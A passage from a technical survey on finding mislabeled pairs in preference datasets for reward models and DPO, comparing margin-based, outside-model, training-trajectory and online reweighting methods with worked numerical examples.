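The 25% figure comes from pairs that the models had trained on, while the GPT-4 check used held-out pairs. The difference matters because training pushes hardest on the very pairs that a search for errors should find. One update on a pair with margin $m$ changes that pair's own margin by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert \nabla m \rVert^2,$$

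where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert \nabla m \rVert^2$ measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the model's parameters. This quantity is never negative, so a pair's own update always moves its margin towards the recorded label. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the reversed label. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so with equal responsiveness the contradicted pair gets about seven times the push.

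A pair like the study-advice example, at −5.86, stays negative after such a push. But a flipped pair whose held-out margin would have been −0.5 may well end up above zero, and no rule based on negative margins will then find it. Averaging over ten models doesn't help, since all ten trained on the same wrong label and their margins moved the same way.

The effect grows with each pass over the data. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training and validation sets rose almost together during the first pass. After that, training accuracy kept improving while validation accuracy stalled or fell slightly. The peak at 4,500 steps fits this pattern, because at 32 pairs per step it comes near the end of the first pass. They trained for one pass, which limits memorization but doesn't eliminate it. Their models were roughly 66% to 71% accurate on the validation set, so about 29% to 34% of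 the validation pairs had negative margins, compared with 25% of the training pairs. Memorization may explain part of that gap, and averaging probably explains another part, since the 25% is for the mean of ten models and the accuracies are for single models.

The same ten training runs could have produced held-out scores. If each model had trained on a random half of the prompts, each pair would have been held out from about five of the ten models, and those models' margins for the pair could have been averaged. Each model would have learned from less data, so its scores would have been somewhat less accurate.

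Another option is a public reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored five public datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the fifth, a set of coding problems, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to recognize. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some preference decisions were arbitrary or involved nearly identical responses.

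Some of the disagreement must also come from FsfairX itself. If the outside model is wrong on a share $e$ of the pairs, independently of the labels, and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, then the two disagree on a share

$$d = \varepsilon(1-e) + (1-\varepsilon)e.$$

With $d$ at 25%, a model error rate of 5% implies a flip rate of 22%, and an error rate of 15% implies 14%. A model with a 25% error rate would show the same disagreement even if no pairs were flipped. FsfairX was also trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so its scores are not fully held out if that mixture overlaps with the datasets under inspection.

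A committee of outside models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) found in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* that over 25% of HH-RLHF pairs had low or no agreement with such a committee. The models can still share biases, particularly if they were trained on the same public data.

An outside committee could reveal an error that most of a dataset's annotators make, which even held-out scores from a model trained on their labels would not reveal. But if a developer has told annotators to prefer very short answers, for example, the committee will contradict many correct labels, while a model trained on the dataset will not.

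### What the spread between models adds

When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs into twenty groups by mean margin, the average spread of the margin was low and stable in the middle groups and rose at both ends. They infer that the models disagree more on strong preferences and on serious errors. Three of their examples show the same pattern. In the third, the user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one complies. The last column gives the approximate spread of the probability, which is the spread of the margin multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that corresponds to the mean margin.

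| Pair | Mean margin | Spread of the margin | Approximate spread of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 5.5 percentage points |
| Singer's address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.01 percentage points |

The models can agree on which response is better even where their margins are widely spread, as they are at the ends. In any set of ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. The highest of the ten margins for the study-advice pair is therefore at most −5.86 + 3 × 0.75 = −3.61, so all ten contradict the label. On the running pair, some models must have scored one response higher and some the other, because ten margins with the same sign and a mean that close to zero could not have a spread of 0.22.

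Differences in scale between the models could produce much of the U shape. If the models broadly agree but some stretch their scores more than others, the spread grows with the size of the margin in either direction. A variation in scale of about 10% between models would alone give a spread of about 0.6 for the study-advice pair and 0.9 for the singer's address, fairly close to the reported values. Three pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, but it would be a mistake to treat a large spread at the ends as a sign of doubt.

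On the probability scale, the order reverses and the running pair has by far the largest spread. *S-EPOA* (2024), which trains agents on comparisons between short segments of behavior, derives this pattern in general. If every score has a random error of the same size, disagreement about the probability grows as the two options get closer in true reward. Anyone using the spread therefore has to choose a scale, because the same ten models' spread is largest at the ends of one scale and in the middle of the other.

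The ratio of the mean margin to the spread is more informative than either alone. Suppose two pairs both have a mean margin of −0.5, but the first has a spread of 0.1 and the second a spread of 1.5. For the first, all ten models score the rejected response slightly higher, which suggests a close pair. For the second, several models probably score the chosen response higher, and the negative mean could be due to chance. Neither pair deserves a confident flag, and training more models could help settle only the second. A confident flag needs a mean margin far below zero both in absolute terms and relative to the spread, as in the study-advice pair.

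The spread of margins across reward models captures only the uncertainty that varies between training runs. Ten models with the same design and training data will share biases, such as favoring longer responses, and their margins will then contradict correct labels with little spread.

The spread between reward models also does not measure disagreement between people. For reward models that output a single score, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses a small absolute margin to predict which pairs annotators will disagree about. A small margin cannot distinguish these pairs from pairs whose responses are about equally good. The paper compares single-score models with models that output a distribution of scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score. Its datasets have judgments from several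 people for each pair, so they show directly where people differ, but most public datasets have only one label per pair.

### Large margins and consistent margins

Researchers sometimes treat a large margin, whether positive or negative, as a sign of good data. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train one reward model and rank pairs by the absolute value of the margin. By "consistent" they mean that margins vary little between pairs within a dataset, not that different models agree.

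To check their ranking, they had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF training pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest absolute margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on fewer than 40%, and it matched the recorded label less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest, it was unanimous on more than half and matched the recorded label 83% of the time. A single model's absolute margin therefore gives some indication of how clear-cut a pair is.

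Ranking pairs by absolute margin is a poor way to find errors, though. The study-advice pair, with an absolute margin of 5.86, would rank near the top, so a filter that keeps the top pairs would keep its wrong label. The sign of the margin matters even in Lin and colleagues' own theory, which compares the loss under one recorded label with the average loss over many repeated annotations. If annotators would choose the recorded label with probability $p$, the two losses differ by $(1-p)\,|m|$ for that pair. They estimate $p$ as $\sigma(m)$, which makes the difference 0.07 at a margin of 4 and 3.9 at a margin of −4. Pairs with negative margins therefore distort training most. Their derivation excludes these pairs by assuming that $p$ is at least 0.5, which amounts to assuming that no pairs are flipped.

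### Reading a dataset's overall noise from its margins

If label errors shrink margins, it is tempting to use the average margin as a gauge of how noisy a dataset is. The swapping experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* provides a test, because the number of added errors is known. It used 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and measured every model on 8,552 test pairs with unchanged labels, repeating each swap rate with five DeBERTa models and three Gemma models. While the mean margin halved at a swap rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, accuracy changed much less at first, as these DeBERTa results show:

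| Training labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice differs from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which a developer would hardly notice, but the model's choice changed on 11% of the test pairs, so about 6% went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on identical clean data would also differ on some pairs, but the result shows that accuracy can stay nearly the same while the pairs a margin rule would flag change.

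Swapping labels uniformly shrinks margins without lowering accuracy, because the evidence gets weaker but still favors the better response. By the formula for uniform noise, swapping a share $s$ of the labels multiplies each probability's distance from 0.5 by $1 - 2s$. At a swap rate of 30%, a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.65. The margin falls from 2 to about 0.6, but the better response still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change.

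By the same formula, a calibrated model's small margins shrink by the factor $1 - 2s$ and its large ones shrink faster, so its mean margin should halve by the time roughly 25% of the labels are swapped. DeBERTa's halved at 16%, but Gemma's did not halve until almost 33%, apparently because the larger model's scores stayed more confident than its training data justified. A halved margin can therefore correspond to different swap rates in different models, and a developer with one noisy dataset does not know what the margin would have been with clean labels. Many close pairs would also lower the mean margin.

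The same flip rate can produce very different average margins, depending on which pairs are flipped. The study also tested two targeted ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping the pairs with the highest margins left the signal largely intact, but swapping those with the lowest margins nearly destroyed it. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' retraining, in which pairs with margins near zero taught the model almost nothing and reversing the lowest tenths helped. The study describes its low-margin pairs as ambiguous, so it may have swapped pairs with margins close to zero while Wang and colleagues reversed pairs with strongly negative ones. Even then, Wang and colleagues' results would suggest a smaller effect.

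Counting negative margins is no better for estimating how many labels are wrong. DeBERTa's accuracy with no added errors was about 67%, so roughly 33% of the held-out pairs already had negative margins. If 10% of all labels were swapped, including those in a similar set of pairs being inspected, the share of negative margins in that set would rise only to about 37%, because many of the swapped pairs would go from negative to positive margins. A slightly weaker reward model could just as easily cause that four-point difference.

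HH-RLHF also contained errors before the experiment began. *Aligning to Illusions* estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%, so the lower estimate can hold only if much of the disagreement came from close or contested pairs rather than errors. If 12.5% of the labels were already wrong, the mean margin halved at a total noise level of about 25% for DeBERTa and 37% for Gemma.

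A developer cannot find the share $b$ of labels that were wrong at the outset by deliberately swapping more labels either. Swapping a random share $s$ of the labels multiplies each probability's distance from 0.5 by $1 - 2s$, whatever the value of $b$. Estimating $b$ requires outside information, most directly from a random sample of pairs that trusted annotators have relabeled.

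## What does the course of training add to a single final score?

The margins discussed so far come from finished models. By the end of training, a model may have memorized some of the wrong labels, but its earlier scores may still contradict them. Researchers in image classification therefore began to record each example's loss trajectory, meaning its loss or margin throughout training. Most of their measures date from 2017 to 2020 and assume many epochs (passes over the data), but reward models and DPO policies often train for only one.

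### Regular examples first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small image classifier for a single epoch from 100 random starting points. Across these runs, many real images were classified correctly almost every time and many others wrongly almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They conclude that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorize individual examples later.

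According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), the correct labels dominate the gradient, which is the combined push of all the examples on the model's parameters, early in training. The network then predicts the true class even for many mislabeled images. Later it memorizes their wrong labels and loses that accuracy.

The loss for preference pairs works the same way, because the push from a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose 10% of the pairs are flipped and all pairs respond equally to training. While every margin is zero, the flipped pairs supply 10% of the total push. Once the correct pairs reach a margin of 2 and the flipped pairs fall to −2, the flipped pairs supply about 45%. By then the model has learned most of what it can from the correct pairs, and further training increasingly fits the flipped ones.

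Most of the evidence for this order comes from labels that researchers changed at random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared such labels with real crowd workers' mistakes on the CIFAR image datasets, at matched error rates. The networks memorized the human mistakes more easily, probably because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. A wrong label on such an image conflicts less with the rest of the data, so it is easier to fit. If preference annotators also err mostly on close pairs, trajectories will reveal fewer of their errors than tests with randomly reversed labels suggest.

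### Small losses and forgotten examples

The simplest use of this order is small-loss selection, which trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, keep a share $R(T)$ of each batch in epoch $T$:

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

They set $\tau$ to the share of wrong labels and $T_k$ to 10. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the method keeps 98% of each batch in the first epoch and 80% from the tenth epoch onwards. It discards little at first because the network has not yet memorized anything, and it reaches the full 20% before memorization sets in.

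A network that picks its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Han and colleagues therefore proposed co-teaching, which trains two networks from different starting points and has each select the examples on which the other trains. They tested it on images of handwritten digits after changing 45% of each digit's labels to one particular wrong digit. Ordinary training reached 57% accuracy on the test images, and co-teaching reached 88%. When 20% of the labels were changed at random instead, co-teaching reached 97%, slightly below a method that models the error rates directly.

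For preference pairs, small-loss selection drops a fixed number of the lowest-margin pairs from each batch, regardless of how many pairs in the batch are flipped. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) uses a version of this rule as a baseline for DPO, removing the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins from each group of batches. In its data, 20% or 40% of the pairs are deliberately mismatched, so even a perfect ranking would leave at least half of the bad pairs in training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also includes sample-selection methods among its baselines for reward models.

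Other researchers have extended the exchange between models. In *TREND* (2025), three reward models for robot learning pass their small-loss pairs to one another. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) train two reward models that select pairs for each other. At the start of every epoch, they sort the data from the largest margin to the smallest, which they call a curriculum.

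Their experiments with HH-RLHF show how much it matters which model selects the pairs. With 40% of the labels reversed, a single model that filtered each batch by its own loss scored 67.6% on RewardBench. A single model that followed the curriculum without filtering scored 71.5%, and the pair of models scored 74.4%. A low loss under the model being trained is therefore a poor reason to trust a label, at least when so many labels are wrong.

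The share of pairs to drop still has to be estimated separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the flip rate.

Forgetting is another sign that a label conflicts with the rest of the data. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, record whether the network classifies an example correctly each time the example comes up in training. Let $a_i^t$ be 1 if example $i$ is right at its $t$-th appearance and 0 if it is wrong. A forgetting event occurs when

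$$a_i^t = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad a_i^{t+1} = 0.$$

When 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were randomly changed, the images that the network forgot most often were mislabeled ones. Every wrong label that the network learned was forgotten at least once. But the network also repeatedly forgot correctly labeled images with unusual features. Even with the original labels, only 31% of the images went through all five runs without being forgotten.

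For a preference pair, a forgetting event occurs when the margin is positive at one appearance and negative at the next. A close pair can have many forgetting events, because small changes in the model are enough to change the sign of a margin near zero. A flipped pair whose margin stays negative has none, because the model never learned its label. Toneva and colleagues treat such examples as forgotten infinitely often when they sort the data, which puts these flipped pairs at the top of the list and many close pairs just below them.

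### Averages over training

A count of forgetting events ignores how far the margin falls. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin itself over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m^{(t)}$$

In classification, the margin is the network's raw output for the assigned class minus its highest output for any other class. A preference pair has only two options, so the same formula gives the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

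Their cut-off is much harder to carry over. A negative average is not enough to mark an image as mislabeled, because with 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images also had one. Pleiss and colleagues therefore assign some of the images to a made-up extra class. The network can fit those labels only by memorizing them, so the images behave like mislabeled ones. The method then counts any other image as mislabeled if its average is below the 99th percentile of this group's averages.

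A preference pair has no third option to serve as the fake class. The obvious substitute is to reverse the labels of randomly chosen pairs, but this corrects any pair that was already flipped. At a flip rate of 10%, a tenth of the reversed pairs would end up correctly labeled, and these would mostly have the highest averages in the group. The 99th percentile would then fall among them, and the rule would flag about 90% of the correct labels in the dataset. A cut-off at the median of the reversed pairs would avoid this problem but would miss more errors.

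Pleiss and colleagues also stop training before the learning rate first drops, roughly halfway through a normal run, because networks memorize most of the remaining examples after that point. This precaution applies to preference pairs too.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, average probabilities instead of margins and add a measure of how much they move. If $p_e$ is the probability of the recorded label after epoch $e$, then over $E$ epochs

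$$\text{confidence} = \hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat\mu)^2}.$$

For a preference pair, $p_e$ is $\sigma(m_e)$. Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous to the model. Variability here is the spread across one model's training, unlike the spread between finished models that Wang and colleagues measured.

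Average confidence over training is more useful than variability for finding errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences with two possible answers each, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the reversed ones. The classifier made no mistakes on a balanced test set when it used only confidence, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70% when it used only variability. However, they reversed only labels that the model had learned easily, and those errors are the easiest to detect.

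They tested the classifier on real errors in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. It flagged about 15,000 of the roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones to be mislabeled or ambiguous. The classifier's precision for outright errors was lower than 76%, because that figure includes ambiguous examples.

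Several people labeled each example in SNLI's development set, and low confidence often coincided with disagreement among them. Once confidence was known, variability gave little further information about how much they disagreed.

### Four pairs at five checkpoints

The following invented margins are for a model that trains on all four pairs over several epochs. Each column gives the margins at one checkpoint, or saved copy of the model.

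| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.68 |
| Hard, correct label | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Flipped, never fitted | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.38 |
| Flipped, memorized late | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.04 |

A developer can find only one of the two errors from the final margins. The memorized error ends at 1.5 and the hard pair at 0.9, so a developer who checked only the finished model would find the memorized error's wrong label more convincing than the hard pair's label. Averaging the margins over training puts the memorized error below the hard pair, but −0.04 and 0.18 are too close to separate the two reliably.

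Averaging only the first three checkpoints works better. The hard pair's mean is then −0.17 and the memorized error's is −0.70, fairly close to the other flipped pair's −0.97. Stopping early helps here, but the benefit depends on knowing when memorization begins. If the developer stops after the first checkpoint, the hard pair has the lowest margin of the four.

Variability also separates the memorized error from the hard pair in this example. The probability of the recorded label has a standard deviation of 0.20 for the memorized error and 0.11 for the hard pair. But it is 0.14 for the easy pair and 0.12 for the unfitted error, so ranking by variability alone would put an easy, correct pair between the two errors. Forgetting events don't help here, because none of the four margins goes from positive to negative.

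The direction of the early changes is more informative. Between the first two checkpoints, the hard pair's margin rises while the margins of both flipped pairs fall, because training on other pairs teaches the model to prefer the response that the flipped labels mark as rejected. The memorized error's margin rises only when the model starts to fit its label. A correctly labeled pair that is an exception to the general pattern could follow the same path, so a fall and later rise shows that the model memorized the label but not that the label was wrong.

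### Maps of preference data

Zhang and colleagues apply dataset cartography to reward models. For every pair, they compute the mean and variance of the loss across epochs, and the share of epochs in which the model ranked the pair as labeled. Most pairs have a low mean loss and are called "robust". "Non-robust" pairs have high loss and low accuracy, and "ambiguous" pairs have a widely varying loss and near-random predictions. When they inspected the ambiguous group by hand, they found some pairs that people also have trouble telling apart, which suggests that the group contains many close pairs.

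A training test gives only partial support for reading the non-robust group as the flipped pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on data from each group, used them to train chat models, and had GPT-4 compare the chat models' answers with reference answers. On harmlessness prompts, the chat model based on non-robust pairs won 34% of the comparisons and lost 20%. If most of those labels had been backwards, training with the reward model should have made its answers worse. On helpfulness prompts, the same model won 20% and lost 30%, while the model based on ambiguous pairs lost 47%.

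*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar-looking map that does not use the course of training. It scores every response to a prompt with an AI judge, an existing reward model, or a measure of similarity to an answer by GPT-4o, then plots each prompt by the mean and variance of its responses' scores. A prompt's position therefore shows how good its responses are and how much they differ in quality, but not how quickly a model learns the label.

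When a prompt has two responses, the variance is the square of half the margin, so margins of 2 and −2 give the same variance. The map therefore cannot show whether a label is backwards, and Lee and colleagues check labels separately. They compute the cosine similarity between the dataset's list of scores for a prompt's responses and their own list. A low value suggests a labeling error.

One error in UltraFeedback involves a question about who sings a song in the film *Overboard*. The prompt asks for a short answer with no surrounding sentence, and one of the four responses gives only the correct name, LaVern Baker. UltraFeedback scores it 2.75, but gives 3.25 to a response that names Cher, then moves on to an unrelated question. The scores based on GPT-4o's answer are 1.0 for the LaVern Baker response and 0.22 for the Cher response.

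The cosine detects such cases poorly. It is 0.67 for this prompt, and swapping UltraFeedback's scores for those two responses, which would put the correct answer first, raises it only to 0.73. All the scores are positive and UltraFeedback's are close together, so the order of the responses has little effect on the cosine. A measure that first subtracts each list's average, such as ordinary correlation, would change much more.

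### RIME's loss thresholds

In preference-based robot learning, a person compares short clips of a robot's behavior, and a reward model trained on these comparisons guides the robot. New comparisons keep arriving as the robot improves, so a fixed loss cut-off would soon become outdated. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adjusts its cut-off as the reward model's losses change.

Suppose the model fits the true preference in every pair with a loss of at most $\rho$. It then gives the true preference a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. If the recorded label is reversed, its probability is at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

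$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.2, correct labels have losses of at most 0.2 and reversed labels have losses of at least 1.71, which means margins of about −1.5 or lower. This gap shrinks as $\rho$ grows and disappears at 0.69. The guarantee therefore requires a model that ranks every correctly labeled pair as labeled. Reward models for chat fall far short of this. On HH-RLHF, they contradict roughly 30% of held-out labels, and many of those labels are probably correct.

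In practice, Cheng and colleagues estimate $\rho$ from the largest loss among the pairs they trusted in the previous update, and they add a tolerance:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The tolerance protects correctly labeled pairs that can have high losses because the robot has started doing something new. RIME trains on pairs whose losses are below the threshold. It reverses a pair's label if the loss exceeds a second, fixed threshold of 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), which means the model gives the recorded label a probability below 0.1%. Even the study-advice pair, with its mean margin of −5.86, would keep its label.

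Early filtering mistakes can compound, so Cheng and colleagues also give the reward model a warm start. Before any human comparisons arrive, they train it to reward the robot for exploring.

They tested the parts separately on a simulated button-pressing task with 30% of the labels reversed. The robot succeeded 80% of the time with the full method and 22% without any of its parts. The rate fell to 35% without the lower threshold, which leaves out doubtful pairs, and to 51% without the step that reverses the labels of the worst pairs. Leaving out doubtful pairs therefore helped more, though results varied widely across the five runs. These figures measure the robot's performance, so they are only indirect evidence that the filter removed the right labels.

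Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 choices disagreed with an expert-written scoring formula, but RIME still produced consecutive backflips. Some of those disagreements may have been reasonable differences over what a good backflip looks like.

### Following held-out pairs through a single epoch

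Training a reward model or DPO policy for one epoch uses each pair only once. Forgetting events require at least two appearances, so they cannot occur, and an average over epochs contains only one value. The loss at that one appearance is useful in one respect, because the model computes it before training on the pair. But it depends heavily on when the pair appears in training, and in the first batch of a DPO run it is the same for every pair.

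Training for more epochs would give more measurements of each pair, and a second epoch may make the flags more precise, but each pass also gives the model another chance to memorize wrong labels. It is better to save checkpoints during a single epoch and use them to score pairs held out of training. Each of these pairs can be scored at every checkpoint, and the model cannot memorize their labels.

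Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, track held-out pairs in this way to measure how difficult they are for DPO. They define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its implicit margin $m_t$ stays above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{LS} = \min\left\{\, t' : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t' \,\right\}$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60 for the recorded label. A crossing counts only if the margin then stays above the threshold for the rest of the run.

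Gao and colleagues measured the learned step, the point in training at which a model learns a pair, for 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They did this in 40 one-epoch runs, using four language models and ten training subsets for each. The runs learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty depends largely on the pair rather than the particular run. This consistency doesn't show whether late-learned pairs are mislabeled, since a pair with a flipped label would also be learned late in every run. Gao and colleagues argue that most difficult pairs are not errors, and they test this by reversing labels.

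Finding the learned step takes a lot of compute because the pairs must be scored after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that takes less compute, the validation loss, which is the ordinary DPO loss on a held-out pair at the end of training. They split the dataset randomly into two halves, train a model on each half, and use it to score the pairs in the other half. They do this for three random splits, which gives six models. These are called reference models, but they are different from the frozen reference model in the DPO formula. Each pair's validation loss is the average of its three held-out losses.

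The average learned step and the average validation loss rank pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation between 0.92 and 0.93 for the four language models. For held-out pairs, then, the course of training adds little to the final score, at least as a ranking of difficulty. Training trajectories are most useful when a model has trained on the pairs being checked and may have memorized their labels.

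For finding errors, the final loss even has an advantage over the learned step, because it distinguishes between pairs that are never learned. A pair whose margin never settles above 0.4 has no learned step, whether the margin ends at 0.3 or at −3, but its validation loss is 0.55 in the first case and 3.05 in the second. These unlearned pairs include the ones most likely to be flipped.

When a pair is held out, the model never trains on it, so reversing its label only changes the sign of each margin. Held-out tracking finds wrong labels quickly on easy pairs but late, if at all, on hard ones. If the easy pair in the table were held out and flipped, its margins would fall from −0.2 to −2.8, and it would stand out early. The hard pair's margins would fall from 0.4 to −0.9, so its wrong label would look right at first.

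The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of checkpoints. Scoring a pair takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it. For a reward model, training on two halves and scoring every pair once at the end takes about 1.3 times as much computation as one ordinary epoch. Scoring every pair at five checkpoints takes about 2.7 times as much, and using three random splits with only a final score takes about 4 times as much. Gao and colleagues also reduced the computation by using a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs and order the training data for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model still benefited, though slightly less than from its own ranking.

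## How does a DPO policy flag pairs during its own training?

Scoring held-out pairs takes extra training runs, but DPO already computes an implicit margin for every pair to calculate its loss. Several recent methods use that margin to judge the label immediately and adjust how strongly the pair influences the policy. This adds almost no computation. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) timed 110 training steps at 377 seconds with their method and 378 seconds with plain DPO.

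In the first epoch, this margin is effectively a held-out score, although it comes from a partly trained policy. From the second epoch on, the policy has already been trained on the label being checked.

### Why a fixed cut-off flags more and more pairs

Implicit margins start at zero and spread out during training, so a fixed cut-off on raw margins flags a growing share of the data, as Luo and colleagues point out. For example, this would happen if the margins followed a bell curve whose mean is half its standard deviation, and training stretched the curve without changing the order of the pairs.

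| Standard deviation of the margins | Pairs with a margin below −0.5 | Pairs more than 0.85 standard deviations below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 8.9% |

The fixed cut-off eventually flags about 25 times as many pairs as at the start, even though the policy ranks no pair differently. Treating the flagged pairs can make this worse, because contradicted pairs hold the margins down and reducing their influence lets the margins grow further.

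A raw cut-off also depends on the constant β in the implicit margin. A margin of −0.5 corresponds to a shift of 5 in log-probability when β is 0.1, but a shift of 50 when β is 0.01, the value that Luo et al. and Cho et al. both use. Dividing each margin by the spread of all the margins removes the effect of β and the drift.

Standardizing the margins this way is unreliable early in training. A policy that has learned almost nothing still has some pairs 0.85 standard deviations below zero, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes small random differences look like strong evidence of mislabeling. Methods that standardize therefore need a period of ordinary training before they start flagging pairs.

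### RE-PO: estimating labels and annotators together

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the raw margins. They assume that every pair has a true preference, which the annotator may have recorded wrongly. Annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the share of that annotator's labels that match the true preference. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the policy's probability for the recorded label, then the probability that the label is correct is

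$$q = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

If the policy gives a pair's label a probability of 0.10 and the annotator's reliability is 0.8, the numerator is 0.08 and the denominator is 0.08 + 0.18, so $q$ is 0.31. If the annotator's reliability were 0.95, $q$ would be 0.68. The policy disagrees with the label equally in both cases, but the label looks wrong only when it comes from the less reliable annotator.

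RE-PO then updates the policy and the reliabilities. The policy trains on both possible labels, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\text{loss} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The new reliability of an annotator is the average $q$ of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues move the old value a small step towards the average in each batch:

$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \alpha\,\bar q_k$$

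They set α to 0.1 and start every reliability at 0.9. The method alternates between estimating the labels and updating everything else, which is a form of expectation–maximization. Before the first update, every $p$ is 0.5, so every pair has the same $q$, equal to the starting reliability.

For DPO, the formula for $q$ simplifies to

$$q = \sigma\!\left(m + \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}\right),$$

so an annotator's reliability just adds a constant to the margins of all their pairs. If the dataset doesn't record who labeled what, RE-PO ranks the pairs exactly as their raw margins do. Cao and colleagues were in this position with their UltraFeedback data and assumed a single virtual annotator. MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, lets the method use the differences between people.

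The drift also affects RE-PO, as the simplified formula shows. A label looks more likely wrong than right when its margin is below −2.2 at a reliability of 0.9, or below −1.4 at 0.8. As margins grow in size, more pairs fall below the threshold. Each $q$ approaches 0 or 1, and an annotator's estimated reliability approaches the share of their labels that the policy agrees with. A careful annotator with unusual preferences would then get a low reliability estimate, which would make all their labels more suspect.

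Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the policy's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They also tested the estimates with a small model on copies of UltraFeedback with known amounts of added noise, using GPT-4o's labels to determine the true reliability. The estimates stayed close to the true values as the noise increased. This is good evidence that the method estimates average reliability accurately, but it doesn't show that the method flags the pairs that are actually mislabeled.

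RE-PO's loss pushes the margin towards the recorded label with a strength of $q - p$, which is positive whenever the annotator's reliability is above one half. In the example, the push is 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21, compared with 0.90 in plain DPO. If $p$ were 0.01, it would be only 0.03. RE-PO therefore barely trains on the pairs that most contradict the policy. Cao and colleagues write that a very low $q$ reverses the training direction, but their formulas imply that this happens only for annotators whose estimated reliability is below one half.

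### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues standardize each margin with running averages of the mean μ and variance $v$ of recent margins:

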